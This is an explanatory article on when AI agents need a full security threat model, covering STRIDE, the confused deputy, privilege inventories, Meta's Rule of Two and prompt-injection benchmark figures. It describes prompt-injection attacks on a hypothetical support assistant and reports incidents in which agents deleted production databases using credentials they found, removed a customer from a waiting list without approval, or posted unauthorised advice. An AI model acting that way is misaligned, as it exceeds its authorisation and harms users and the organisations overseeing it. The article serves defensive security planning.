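# When an AI agent needs a full security threat model, and when a lighter check is enough

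## What threat modelling is, and why AI agents complicate it

Threat modelling means studying a system for security problems before anyone exploits them. The people who build or run the system describe how it works, list what could go wrong, decide what to do about each item and check whether they have done enough. The written result is a threat model. Adam Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, dates important early work at Microsoft to roughly 1999. Software at that time followed fixed rules. AI agents are much less predictable, and an organisation that wants to use one has to decide whether half an hour of threat modelling is enough or whether the agent needs most of a working week.

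### A support assistant

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions through tools. Suppose a company that sells subscriptions uses an agent to answer its support email, and a customer writes in about a double charge. The software around the model combines the company's instructions and the customer's email into a single block of text, called a prompt. The model first outputs a request to look up the customer's account. The software runs the lookup, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a finished reply, which the software sends without an employee reading it first.

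That last step separates an agent from a chatbot. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom distinguish generative AI, which produces text or images for a person to use, from agents, which go on to act without waiting for a person.

The mailbox reader, the account lookup and the mail sender are the assistant's tools. Each needs a credential, a secret key or token that proves to the database or mail server that a request comes from a permitted party. A credential usually gives more access than any one email requires. The lookup's credential, for example, has to cover every customer, because the company cannot know who will write next. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit that publishes free security advice, adds that the machine accounts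 using such credentials may lack the oversight that comes with a person's login session.

The assistant may also have memory, which is whatever the software keeps from one step or conversation to the next, such as a customer's preferred language or a rule about late refunds. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker plants a false refund policy in the shared memory of a customer-service application, and other agents then apply it.

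Anyone who knows the support address can send an email that ends by telling the assistant to look up another person's account and include the details in its reply. If the assistant complies, the sender has carried out a prompt injection, which means getting an agent to follow an outsider's instructions by placing text where the agent will read it. NIST, the US standards institute, calls prompt injection aimed at agents "agent hijacking". The email is an example of untrusted input, which is any content that an outsider can write or alter and the agent will read.

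### The four questions

Most modern threat modelling works through four questions. In the wording of the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, a team starts with "What are we working on?" and then considers "What can go wrong?" For each problem it finds, it asks "What are we going to do about it?" and, once the work is finished, "Did we do a good enough job?" The questions are deliberately plain because Shostack, one of the fifteen, wants both the chief executive and the intern to be able to answer them.

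Teams usually answer "What are we working on?" with a data flow diagram, which has boxes for the parts of the system and arrows for the data that moves between them. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends one as a minimum, with just enough detail to show the security properties. For the support assistant, arrows run from the customer to the mailbox and from the mailbox to the assistant. Other arrows connect the assistant to the account database and to the language model, which often runs on another company's computers. The last arrow runs back to the customer.

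The team draws a trust boundary across some of these arrows, where data or instructions pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. The customer's email crosses one on its way into the company. MAESTRO's *Quickstart*, part of a free playbook for threat-modelling AI agents, puts email senders in the untrusted zone with the rest of the internet. Microsoft's general advice is that the team may need to validate or block data that crosses a boundary. But a support assistant can't do its job if it blocks customers' email, so the team has to let the untrusted text in and look for ways to protect the system at later steps.

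The diagram is most useful for showing parts that people overlook. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an imaginary support agent much like this one, to which the organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without properly checking what it can access. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on old permission decisions, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A diagram showing only the customer, the assistant and the database would have left out the component that let the attacker in.

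To answer "What can go wrong?", many teams use STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that Kohnfelder and Garg devised at Microsoft in the 1990s. The team considers whether each kind applies to each part of the diagram.

| Category | Meaning | On the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | Someone writes from an address that imitates a customer's and asks about that customer's account |
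| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | An outsider gets a false refund rule into the assistant's memory |
| Repudiation | Acting and then denying it | A customer denies having asked for a cancellation, and the company has no log to settle it |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people who should not have it | A reply to one customer contains another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading the system | A flood of very long emails uses up the budget for the language model, and real customers wait |
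| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions one should not have | An email makes the assistant run a database search that its sender could not run |

Microsoft recommends STRIDE to novices, who might otherwise overlook whole categories of threat, but warns that it does not replace thinking like an attacker. *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), from the security firm Bishop Fox, points out that STRIDE works best when every box in the diagram has one role, whereas an agent has several. The support assistant is a process when it queries the database, a data store when it keeps notes, and something close to an employee when it writes to customers in the company's name. Bishop Fox's example of a system for which STRIDE alone is sufficient is a travel-booking tool that reads from one internal database and makes no autonomous decisions, which means it is barely an agent.

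Shostack lists four answers to "What are we going to do about it?": reduce the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. The company could reduce the risk by restricting the lookup to the account of the person writing, or eliminate it by removing the lookup and letting the assistant answer only general questions. It might well accept that some replies will be clumsy.

Shostack's version of the last question leaves out the word "enough". He grants that the manifesto's wording helps organisations that are just starting, but he thinks it draws attention away from the long run, because it is hard to assess what is good enough. An organisation that settles for a short analysis faces this difficulty, because it has to judge whether that analysis was enough without having done the long one.

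### What agents change

The four questions carry over to agents without alteration. The answers get harder, mostly because of how a language model handles text.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a well-understood attack on websites in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database treats commands and stored data as different things, and they can enforce that separation. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both the company's instructions and the customer's email. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark the email as data or scan it for attacks,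 and some of these measures make attacks harder. Blocking known phrases helps little, since an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

He advises assuming that an attacker could use the agent's tools directly, and considering the worst that could follow. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger isn't allowed to look up accounts, so under this rule the support assistant shouldn't be able to either until something other than the email has confirmed who the sender is.

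Agents can also respond to identical prompts with different actions. The Australian Signals Directorate attributes this to partly random model output and changes in the surrounding context. Passing a test once is therefore weak evidence that the assistant will behave the same way later. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to consider ranges of behaviour, including rare severe failures, and observes that a one-in-a-million event may happen thousands of times a day in a worldwide product. At a small company whose assistant handles 200 emails a day, such a failure would occur about once in fourteen years. That estimate doesn't hold for attacks, because attackers choose their emails and can keep trying until one works. It is safer to base the threat model on what the assistant is able to do than on what it usually does.

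Harm can also occur without an attacker. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that used a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal. The directorate classes this as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that meets the stated objective but defeats its purpose. Its guidance also gives a hypothetical example in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates because they require restarts.

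The gym case is a single incident reported second-hand, so it isn't evidence of how common such behaviour is. But it does expose a gap in the usual method. STRIDE has a category for the effect, since someone's place on a list changed without authorisation, but a team that works through STRIDE by picturing a hostile outsider could easily miss it. Microsoft now tells teams to model accidents as well as attacks. For the support assistant, that means considering what it might promise an angry customer if the company has told it to close complaints quickly.

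### The confused deputy

Much of the danger in the support assistant comes from a problem older than language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes it with what Hardy called a nearly true story from the computing company Tymshare. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the staff had let it write to the system directory that held the statistics file. The same directory held the file of billing records. One user named that file to receive the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

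The compiler had the right to access that file and the user didn't, but the compiler had no way to separate the authority it borrowed from the user from its own. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The support assistant closely fits this description because the customer is entitled to only one account, but the assistant's credential opens all of them, and the customer's email influences which one it opens.

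Hardy's remedy was to have the user pass the compiler a "capability", a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would then write debugging output using only the user's permission. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that no equivalent fix exists inside it. However, the permission can still be narrowed outside the model. If customers log in before messaging the assistant, the company can issue it a token for each conversation that opens only that customer's account, so a successful prompt injection cannot reach any other account. OWASP similarly recommends limiting what the agent may do on a user's behalf and checking that the user is entitled to what the prompt requests.

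Timing matters too. Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became wrong when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission.

### Full reviews, light reviews and tests

A full review is a structured threat model of the whole system, with diagrams, ranked threats, assigned fixes and a record of the remaining risk. It usually takes one to five days. A light review covers only the main data flows and the worst outcomes, and takes half an hour to half a day. These ranges are based on the playbook's estimates. MAESTRO's *Quick Reference* allows two to five days for its most thorough analysis, one to two days for a standard one and two to four hours for a lightweight one.

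The *Quickstart* fits threat modelling into thirty minutes, including ten for listing threats. The session should produce 10 to 15 threats and, for each serious threat, one control to prevent it and one to detect it. The *Quickstart* states that the result is not a complete threat model. Thirty minutes is optimistic for people who do not already know the system well. Microsoft reserves at least two hours for a session and expects participants to spend the first hour reaching a common understanding of the architecture and the scenarios. The *Quickstart* allows fifteen minutes for this.

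Both depths of review are analysis, so a team can do either before the agent exists. Penetration testing needs a working system, which testers try to break into and then report what they got through. In *Threat Modeling*, Shostack contrasts the "random" issues that such tests find with work that starts from the architecture and can address the most important systems first. In red teaming, people play the adversary more broadly, and with an agent they also try to provoke behaviour that nobody intended. For the support assistant, a penetration tester might attack the mail server, while a red team would write hostile emails. Before either kind of testing, the team uses the review to consider the more basic question of whether the assistant should be able to open every account. The review also gives the testers a list of things to try.

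None of this settles how much analysis a particular agent needs. The manifesto calls for "early and frequent analysis", and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends threat modelling when an organisation plans to deploy an agent, but neither specifies how long the work should take. The company with the support assistant still has to choose between an afternoon and a week. It also has to set a deadline, which could be the first customer email or, judging by Hardy's compiler, the day someone proposes to let the assistant issue refunds.

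## Whether the size of the organisation should decide

The simplest way to choose between an afternoon's check and a week-long review would be to count employees. A company of 5,000 would do a full review of every agent, and a company of five would do a light check. Anyone could apply that rule in seconds without examining the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) also gave size some weight after the gym-booking case, when it told organisations that develop software to adopt security practices suited to their "size and risk profile". It did not explain how to weigh one against the other.

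The argument for deciding by headcount is that larger firms have more to lose, attract more attackers, run more agents and can afford specialists. Each point is at least partly true, but the first three concern a firm's exposure to harm, while the last concerns its ability to do a review.

### Exposure and capacity

The best figures on attackers come from the UK's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which the research firm Ipsos ran for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office between August and December 2025. Micro businesses have fewer than ten employees and large ones have 250 or more.

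| Share of UK businesses that | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |
| Suffered a cyber crime in the past year | 17% | 24% | 41% | 48% |
| Review security risks from their immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |

Large firms do report more attacks. Some of the gap may come from better detection, because the survey covers only attacks that firms noticed and were willing to report. Much of the rest is probably phishing, which affected 93% of the businesses that suffered a cyber crime. Phishing messages go to people, so a firm with more mailboxes should expect more of them. An agent's exposure depends instead on what it reads. The support assistant takes email from anyone who has the address, whether the company employs five people or 5,000.

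The survey offers less support for the idea that large firms have more to lose. Among micro and small businesses, the 5% of firms with the highest costs estimated that their most disruptive breach cost £4,000 or more. Among medium and large businesses, the figure was £10,000 or more. That difference is much smaller than the difference in headcount. However, DSIT and the Home Office warn that it is hard to measure rare, very expensive crimes with a survey of this size, so these figures are a poor guide to disasters. A firm's wealth limits how much it can lose, but an agent can only put at risk what it can access. An agent that writes canteen menus for a supermarket chain, for example, puts very little of the chain at risk.

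Larger firms probably run more agents. Medium and large businesses were more likely to be adopting AI, according to *Government publish the Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026*, a summary by the trade association techUK. Having more agents means more reviews, but it doesn't make any single agent more dangerous unless the agents pass work to one another.

Size matters most when it comes to specialists. Large firms are about four times as likely as micro businesses to review their suppliers' security, and far more likely to have a formal incident response plan (76% against 21%). On these measures, capacity rises more steeply with size than reported breaches do. A small company's agent may therefore need a review that the company would struggle to carry out.

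### Small organisations

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms, and its founder, Jer Crane, calls it a small business. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one customers were using. As Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in a separate test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and deleted the production volume with a single request, which took nine seconds.

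Staff had created that token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could delete anything. The backups were in the same volume, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. As a result, customers arrived for their cars on Saturday morning and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

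Railway, the company that hosted the database, recovered all of the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who works there. Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, which Crane had not known he could count on. The company has since put a 48-hour delay on deletions requested through its programming interface, which used to take effect immediately.

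A review that checked where the backups were could have caught part of this in minutes, because Railway's documentation included the sentence "Wiping a volume deletes all backups". In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum about another customer's loss, an employee points to a similar warning that deletion through the programming interface is permanent.

The token would have been harder to catch. Crane says every Railway token had complete authority. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, the staff were wrong about what their token could do. If they had written a threat model from what they believed, they would have described an agent confined to a test environment and probably approved it. They needed to search the agent's machine for credentials and look up what each one allowed.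 This makes permissions harder to use as a criterion than headcount, because a company usually knows how many people it employs but may not know what its agents can access.

In 2026, another Railway user, johanstivenrengifo, reported a similar loss in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*. The user said they had asked Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error, and it deleted the database and a disk holding about 400 MB of production backups, then set up an empty replacement. The short post doesn't indicate the organisation's size. Abdelwahab writes that the agent holds all destructive changes for the user to review. That safeguard may have been added later or failed, or the user may have approved the change without noticing. Even a light review should establish whether an agent used to diagnose faults can also delete data.

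In the gym case, the agent's owner was one person, and another customer lost their place on a waiting list. Few people will write a threat model before asking an assistant to book a class. ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to avoid giving them broad access, which gives much of the same protection. The gym had a better chance of catching the problem by testing whether its booking system enforced its own limits. Its staff numbers wouldn't have helped it judge the risk, and neither would a list of its own agents, because the agent that caused the problem belonged to a customer.

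### Large organisations

The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, which draws on reporting by The Information, describes an incident in March 2026. An engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without authorisation. The colleague followed it, and for nearly two hours employees could access sensitive company and user data they had no right to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

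The agent's relevant permission was to post to a forum, which looks harmless on a list. According to Futurism's *Panic Stations*, a Meta spokesperson stressed that the agent made no technical changes itself. A reviewer might well have required an employee to approve each post, but the engineer could have approved the same bad advice and the colleague could have followed it. The bigger weakness was in the systems outside the agent, which let one person expose so much data by acting on a forum answer. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) also reports an employee's statement that other security issues made the incident more severe. A full review of the agent would probably have reduced the risk without removing it.

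The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 was far larger and did involve attackers. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, recounts it from the company's incident report. In September, an engineer looking for a new job downloaded a coding test containing malware from a fake employer. On 20 October, the attackers used the engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions from Binance's wallets.

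The attackers took about $6.3 billion, and about $2.85 billion of that had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. Binance promised to cover all customer losses. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the company said it had replaced 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October.

It is unclear how much the AI tool did on its own, or whether it counts as an agent. Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the tool was new and that the other steps used familiar methods, including credential reuse and an overly broad deployment permission. If Binance had followed David C's advice and assumed that an attacker could use the tool directly, it might have noticed a route from an ordinary engineer's account to the wallet developers'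 computers. Closing that route would have made the theft harder, though the attackers would still have had the malware and perhaps another way in.

This is the best example for people who would decide by headcount, since nobody could steal $6.3 billion from PocketOS. But the attackers were after the wallets, and an exchange with ten employees can also hold a lot of other people's money and would find the loss much harder to absorb. Binance could pledge to repay its customers within days, while PocketOS was rebuilding reservations by hand.

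### What the incidents can support

Only the Binance case involved an attacker, but this doesn't show that accidents are the main danger with agents, because the incidents became public in very different ways. Crane chose to post about PocketOS, a news site uncovered the Meta incident, and Binance would have struggled to hide a theft of that size. Incident databases don't solve this problem, because they often depend on the same press coverage. The AI Incident Database's entry on Meta, *Incident 1471*, summarises news reports and attaches "reportedly" and "allegedly" to the main claims.

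The cases show that an agent at a small company can cause serious harm, and anyone who gives every small company a light review has to assume that this won't happen. It's unclear from the cases whether agents at small companies are more or less likely to cause harm than agents at large ones, because nobody knows how many agents at either ran over the same period without trouble.

### How many organisations check first

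The available survey figures are too coarse to show whether large firms already review their agents more often. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) found that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% consists of 40% that review tools periodically before deployment and 24% that do a single assessment. According to TechRadar's *Businesses are finally taking action to crack down on AI security risks*, the Forum produced the report with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

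The British figure is much lower. Of the businesses using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had practices or processes to manage its security risks. Some of these businesses had no AI yet and so had less to manage. The samples differ too. The Forum's "small" employers have up to 1,000 staff, while the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* explains that the British survey uses random sampling and includes micro businesses. The British figure is probably the better guide to an ordinary small firm.

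Neither headline figure separates large firms from small ones, and both cover AI in general rather than agents specifically. An organisation could also answer yes after anything from a short checklist to a five-day review. The surveys don't show whether large firms review more of their agents, or review them better.

The Forum found that 70% of employers with more than 100,000 staff had increased their focus on threat intelligence in response to geopolitical tension, compared with 30% of those with 1,000 or fewer. The Forum suggests that smaller organisations often lack the capacity to join collective security efforts and may end up accepting risks instead of reducing them.

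A review also uses a larger share of a small company's time. If one person spends five days on it, that is 20% of a week's staff time at a company of five, and 0.2% at a company of 500. The small company may also have nobody who has done such a review before, although 44% of UK micro businesses have an outside security provider who might help.

Headcount is therefore a reasonable guide to who can do a review, how long it will take them and what other work they will have to postpone, but a poor guide to whether the agent needs one. A small firm may be exempt from some legal duties, but its agent can still delete just as much. If the firm can't spare the time for a full review, it can reduce the agent's access until a light review is enough, as PocketOS could have done, starting with the token.

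## Listing what the agent can read, change and send

PocketOS's staff knew what access they had meant to give their coding agent, but they had no list of what it could reach. Such a list, an inventory of privileges, covers every permission the agent can use, whether or not its task needs it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, uses the term "reachable surface" for what the list describes: the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The team should make the inventory before choosing between a light and a full review, because the choice depends on what they find.

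### Making the list

Tools are the easiest place to start. The software around the model has to describe each tool to it, so a list already exists somewhere in the code or settings. The team should list each tool's actions separately and note whether each one reads, changes or sends something. For example, a connection to a ticketing system might let the agent search tickets, edit them, email customers and administer the whole system. OpenAI warns that approving a familiar service doesn't mean approving everything it offers.

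The next step is to look up the permissions of each key or token at the service that issued it, because its name may be misleading. OpenAI suggests working out which services a stolen token would affect.

The team needs to know who can write to each data source. Even a company's own customer database has some fields that contain whatever customers typed into a form. The agent's memory belongs on the list too. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article by McKerchar published by the security firm Sophos, compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that loads in every session.

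Outgoing channels are easy to miss because some tools that seem only to read can also send data. If an agent can open any web address, an attacker can get it to open one on the attacker's server with a customer's details in it, and the server then has those details. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which sets out a design rule for agents, deals with this in its example of a travel assistant, which may open addresses from trusted sources but not addresses it has put together itself.

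### Permissions that nobody wrote down

An agent that runs under an employee's account can open whatever that employee can, including folders left over from a previous job. The Australian Signals Directorate gives two examples of overly broad access: a calendar bot that sees everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The design document won't show what the agent can actually reach, but an administrator can look up the account's current permissions or log in as the agent and check.

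Shared keys cause a similar problem. If a reporting agent uses the same key as a billing agent, it can do everything the billing agent can, even if nobody asks it to. To find shared keys, the team can search for the same key in more than one place, or check the issuing service's logs for a key used on several machines.

Many services give each token a scope, the set of actions it permits, and some scopes are very broad. A quick check is to use the agent's credential for a harmless request that should fail, such as reading an invented test customer's record while handling a different customer. If the request succeeds, the credential permits more than the task requires. Nobody should test deletion this way on a live system.

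The easiest entry to underestimate is a shell, a tool that lets the agent run any command on a computer. It takes up one line in the list of tools, but it lets the agent open every file its account can open, use any credentials it finds there and often contact the internet. OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted outgoing network access can bypass controls on the agent's other tools. A sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses the agent can reach, reduces the problem. McKerchar reports that most agent software includes some kind of sandbox but usually leaves it off by default, so the team has to check whether it is on. Even with a working sandbox, the agent still has the credentials it needs for its job.

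For the support assistant, suppose the team finds the following.

| Part | What the task needs | What the assistant can do | Contains outsiders' text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox reader | Read the email it is answering | Read every email in the support mailbox | Yes |
| Attachment reader | Open files that customers send | Open any file on the server, including a settings file with a billing key | Yes |
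| Account lookup | Read the account of the person writing | Read every customer's account | Some fields |
| Memory | Recall preferences and refund rules | Read and change notes that affect later conversations | Indirectly, through emails |
| Mail sender | Reply to the person writing | Send any text to any address | No |
| Connection to the language model | Get the next step or reply | Pass whole prompts, including account data, to another company | No |

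An attacker could email the assistant instructions to open the settings file and send back the billing key, then use the key to issue refunds from another computer. A threat model based on the design would miss this because the assistant has no tool for issuing refunds. The attack needs both the attachment reader and the mail sender, which is why OpenAI recommends reviewing tools in combination as well as one at a time. Here the developers can simply limit the attachment reader to a single folder.

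### Access and authorisation

An agent can also cause trouble when every permission in its inventory looks reasonable. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The company may well allow payments of that amount to that vendor, but renewing means signing a contract, which has legal consequences, and nobody gave the agent that job.

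OpenAI says an employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and refer it to someone else, and conventional software would stop because the renewal fell outside its rules. An agent, however, may infer that the renewal helps with its task and attempt the payment. OpenAI argues that access to the payment system, even within a spending limit, doesn't mean the organisation has authorised a particular payment.

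The inventory should therefore record what the agent is authorised to do with each permission and what stops it from doing more. Telling the agent not to sign contracts is weak protection, since it may not recognise a renewal as a contract. The payment system could instead accept only invoices that match an existing purchase order and send everything else to a person. However, OpenAI acknowledges that controls that get in the way of legitimate work can push people towards tools with less oversight.

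### The Rule of Two

Meta's rule is a quick way to assess a finished inventory. It concerns three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state, such as a booking or a file, or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. A new session begins with a fresh context window, the text the model works from. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not work on its own. A person has to approve what it does, or the organisation needs "another reliable means of validation".

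Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so an attacker can send a spam email with instructions to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one property blocks the attack.

| Properties kept | Change to Email-Bot | Why the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It processes email only from trusted senders, such as close friends | The spam never reaches the model |
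| A and C | It has no sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment | There is nothing worth stealing |
| A and B | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The private data can't get out |

The first version is only as safe as its filter, because friends forward other people's emails and attackers break into friends' accounts. The second can do little of what an email assistant is for. The third keeps most of the usefulness but takes up somebody's time.

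An agent can also switch pairs during a session. In Meta's example, it starts with A and C, using the internet without access to private data. The software then disables communication and gives the agent access to internal systems. This switch has to be one-way because everything the agent read online is still in its context. If the software later turned communication back on, instructions from a hostile web page could make the agent send out what it had read in the internal systems.

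The support assistant has all three properties, and it can't give up A because customers are strangers. The company could have an employee approve each reply, or it could add the customer logins and single-account tokens described earlier and let the mail sender reply only to the customer who wrote. With the second option, B would arguably no longer apply if the company also kept each customer's memory separate and fixed the attachment reader.

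Meta based its rule partly on Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which describes an agent that can access private data, process untrusted content and communicate externally. Together, these abilities make data theft possible. Meta's rule also covers sensitive systems and changes of state, which matters for agents that do more than handle information. If the support assistant could cancel subscriptions but not send anything, it would fall outside the trifecta, but an attacker could still use an email to make it cancel another customer's subscription.

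### Whether the rule gives false assurance

The PocketOS agent would probably have passed the Rule of Two. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that an outsider's text influenced it, so it had only B and C. Meta's examples of acceptable designs include a coding agent that can change production systems, provided its developers filter out untrustworthy data. A team that took passing the rule as proof of safety could have approved the agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

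Meta says the rule is not sufficient protection against agents' mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, or against less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in a reply. A design that follows the rule can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta also says the rule supplements rather than replaces least privilege, the principle of giving a system only the access it needs.

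That is a good reply as long as teams don't treat the rule as proof that an agent is safe. An unsupervised agent with all three properties is clearly exposed to serious attacks, but one with only two may still be dangerous for other reasons. A property also counts as missing only if something outside the model rules it out. Telling Email-Bot to ignore strangers doesn't remove property A, because it still has to read their emails to follow the instruction.

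McKerchar is concerned instead that the agents people want tend to need all three properties. In McKerchar's experience, pilot projects fail when the agent is too constrained to be useful. McKerchar advises assuming that attackers will get control of the model and limiting the damage with controls outside it. Sophos sells some of those controls, but the advice is close to David C's and compatible with Meta's rule. An agent that needs all three can still go ahead if someone has worked out how to contain it, but working that out takes more than half an hour.

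### How often prompt injection succeeds

Having all three properties would matter much less if prompt injection almost never worked. But by October 2025, Nasr and colleagues had tested twelve defences against it for *The Attacker Moves Second*, and McKerchar reports that human attackers got past all of them.

The choice of model clearly matters, and newer models do much better on fixed sets of attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) includes a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan, with 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. Against this model, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The best result for another company's model was 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%.

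Fixed attacks go out of date, however. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave 2.0% after 15 attempts for Anthropic's Opus 5. The September document gives 4.8% for the same model, probably because the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks by then.

Gray Swan also built an automated attacker that learns from its failures, and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, 57% of the attacker's attempts succeeded, and it got through at least once in 38 scenarios. Extra checks on the text that tools returned cut the success rate to 13%, but the attacker still got through in 36 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test far easier for the attacker than real life, because the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic's safety filters redirect some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Without the extra checks,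 all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in this test came through Opus 4.8. A company that picks a model for its resistance to prompt injection should find out whether another model sometimes answers instead.

OpenAI's results also depend on the type of attack. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, its GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on about 0.05% of attacks that came directly from a user, but on 3.77% of those hidden in content such as emails and web pages. OpenAI says its later GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust.

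A particular company's chance of being attacked also depends on how many people try, so none of these percentages measures it. McKerchar writes that the best-known examples are still mostly research demonstrations, but cites a Google study that found 32% more malicious attempts on public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025.

### Why retries matter

Suppose each hostile email has a probability *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* emails succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Fable 5.1's benchmark rate of 0.1%, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The support assistant handles 200 emails a day, so 1,000 in an afternoon would stand out, but 20 a day for 50 days might not.

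Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat show how much difference this makes, with figures for two older Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
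| Opus 5, same benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 controlling a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula is roughly right for a few attempts but overestimates the risk over many, probably because some situations resist nearly every attack and further attempts achieve little. The 63% estimate for the support assistant is therefore probably too high for an attacker who keeps sending standard attacks, though it could be too low for one who learns from the replies. Even a tenth of that risk would be hard to accept for an assistant that can open every customer's account.

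Anthropic points out that repeated attempts also make detection more likely. That helps only if somebody is watching. No employee reads the support assistant's replies before they go out, so the company would need an alert for odd requests, such as one sender's emails leading to lookups of several accounts.

### Findings that call for a full review

Four findings from the inventory should each be a trigger, meaning that the agent needs a full review whatever the size of the organisation:

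- The agent has all three Rule of Two properties in one session, and nothing outside the model requires approval for what it changes or sends.
- The agent has a shell, or can run code in some other way, on a machine where it can also reach live credentials or sensitive data.
- The agent has a credential that goes well beyond its task into production systems, payments or many people's records, and the team can't narrow it. A credential whose permissions nobody can establish belongs here too.
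- The agent could commit the organisation to something outside its task, such as a contract, and only its instructions stand in the way.

The first trigger applies until the access is removed, even if the published success rate for prompt injection is low, because attackers can retry. The support assistant currently meets this trigger, but with customer logins, restricted replies, separate memories and a confined attachment reader, it could need only a light review. The team should check that those limits work before relying on them, and recheck the inventory whenever a tool gains a new action. If the assistant passes work to other agents, their permissions count as well.

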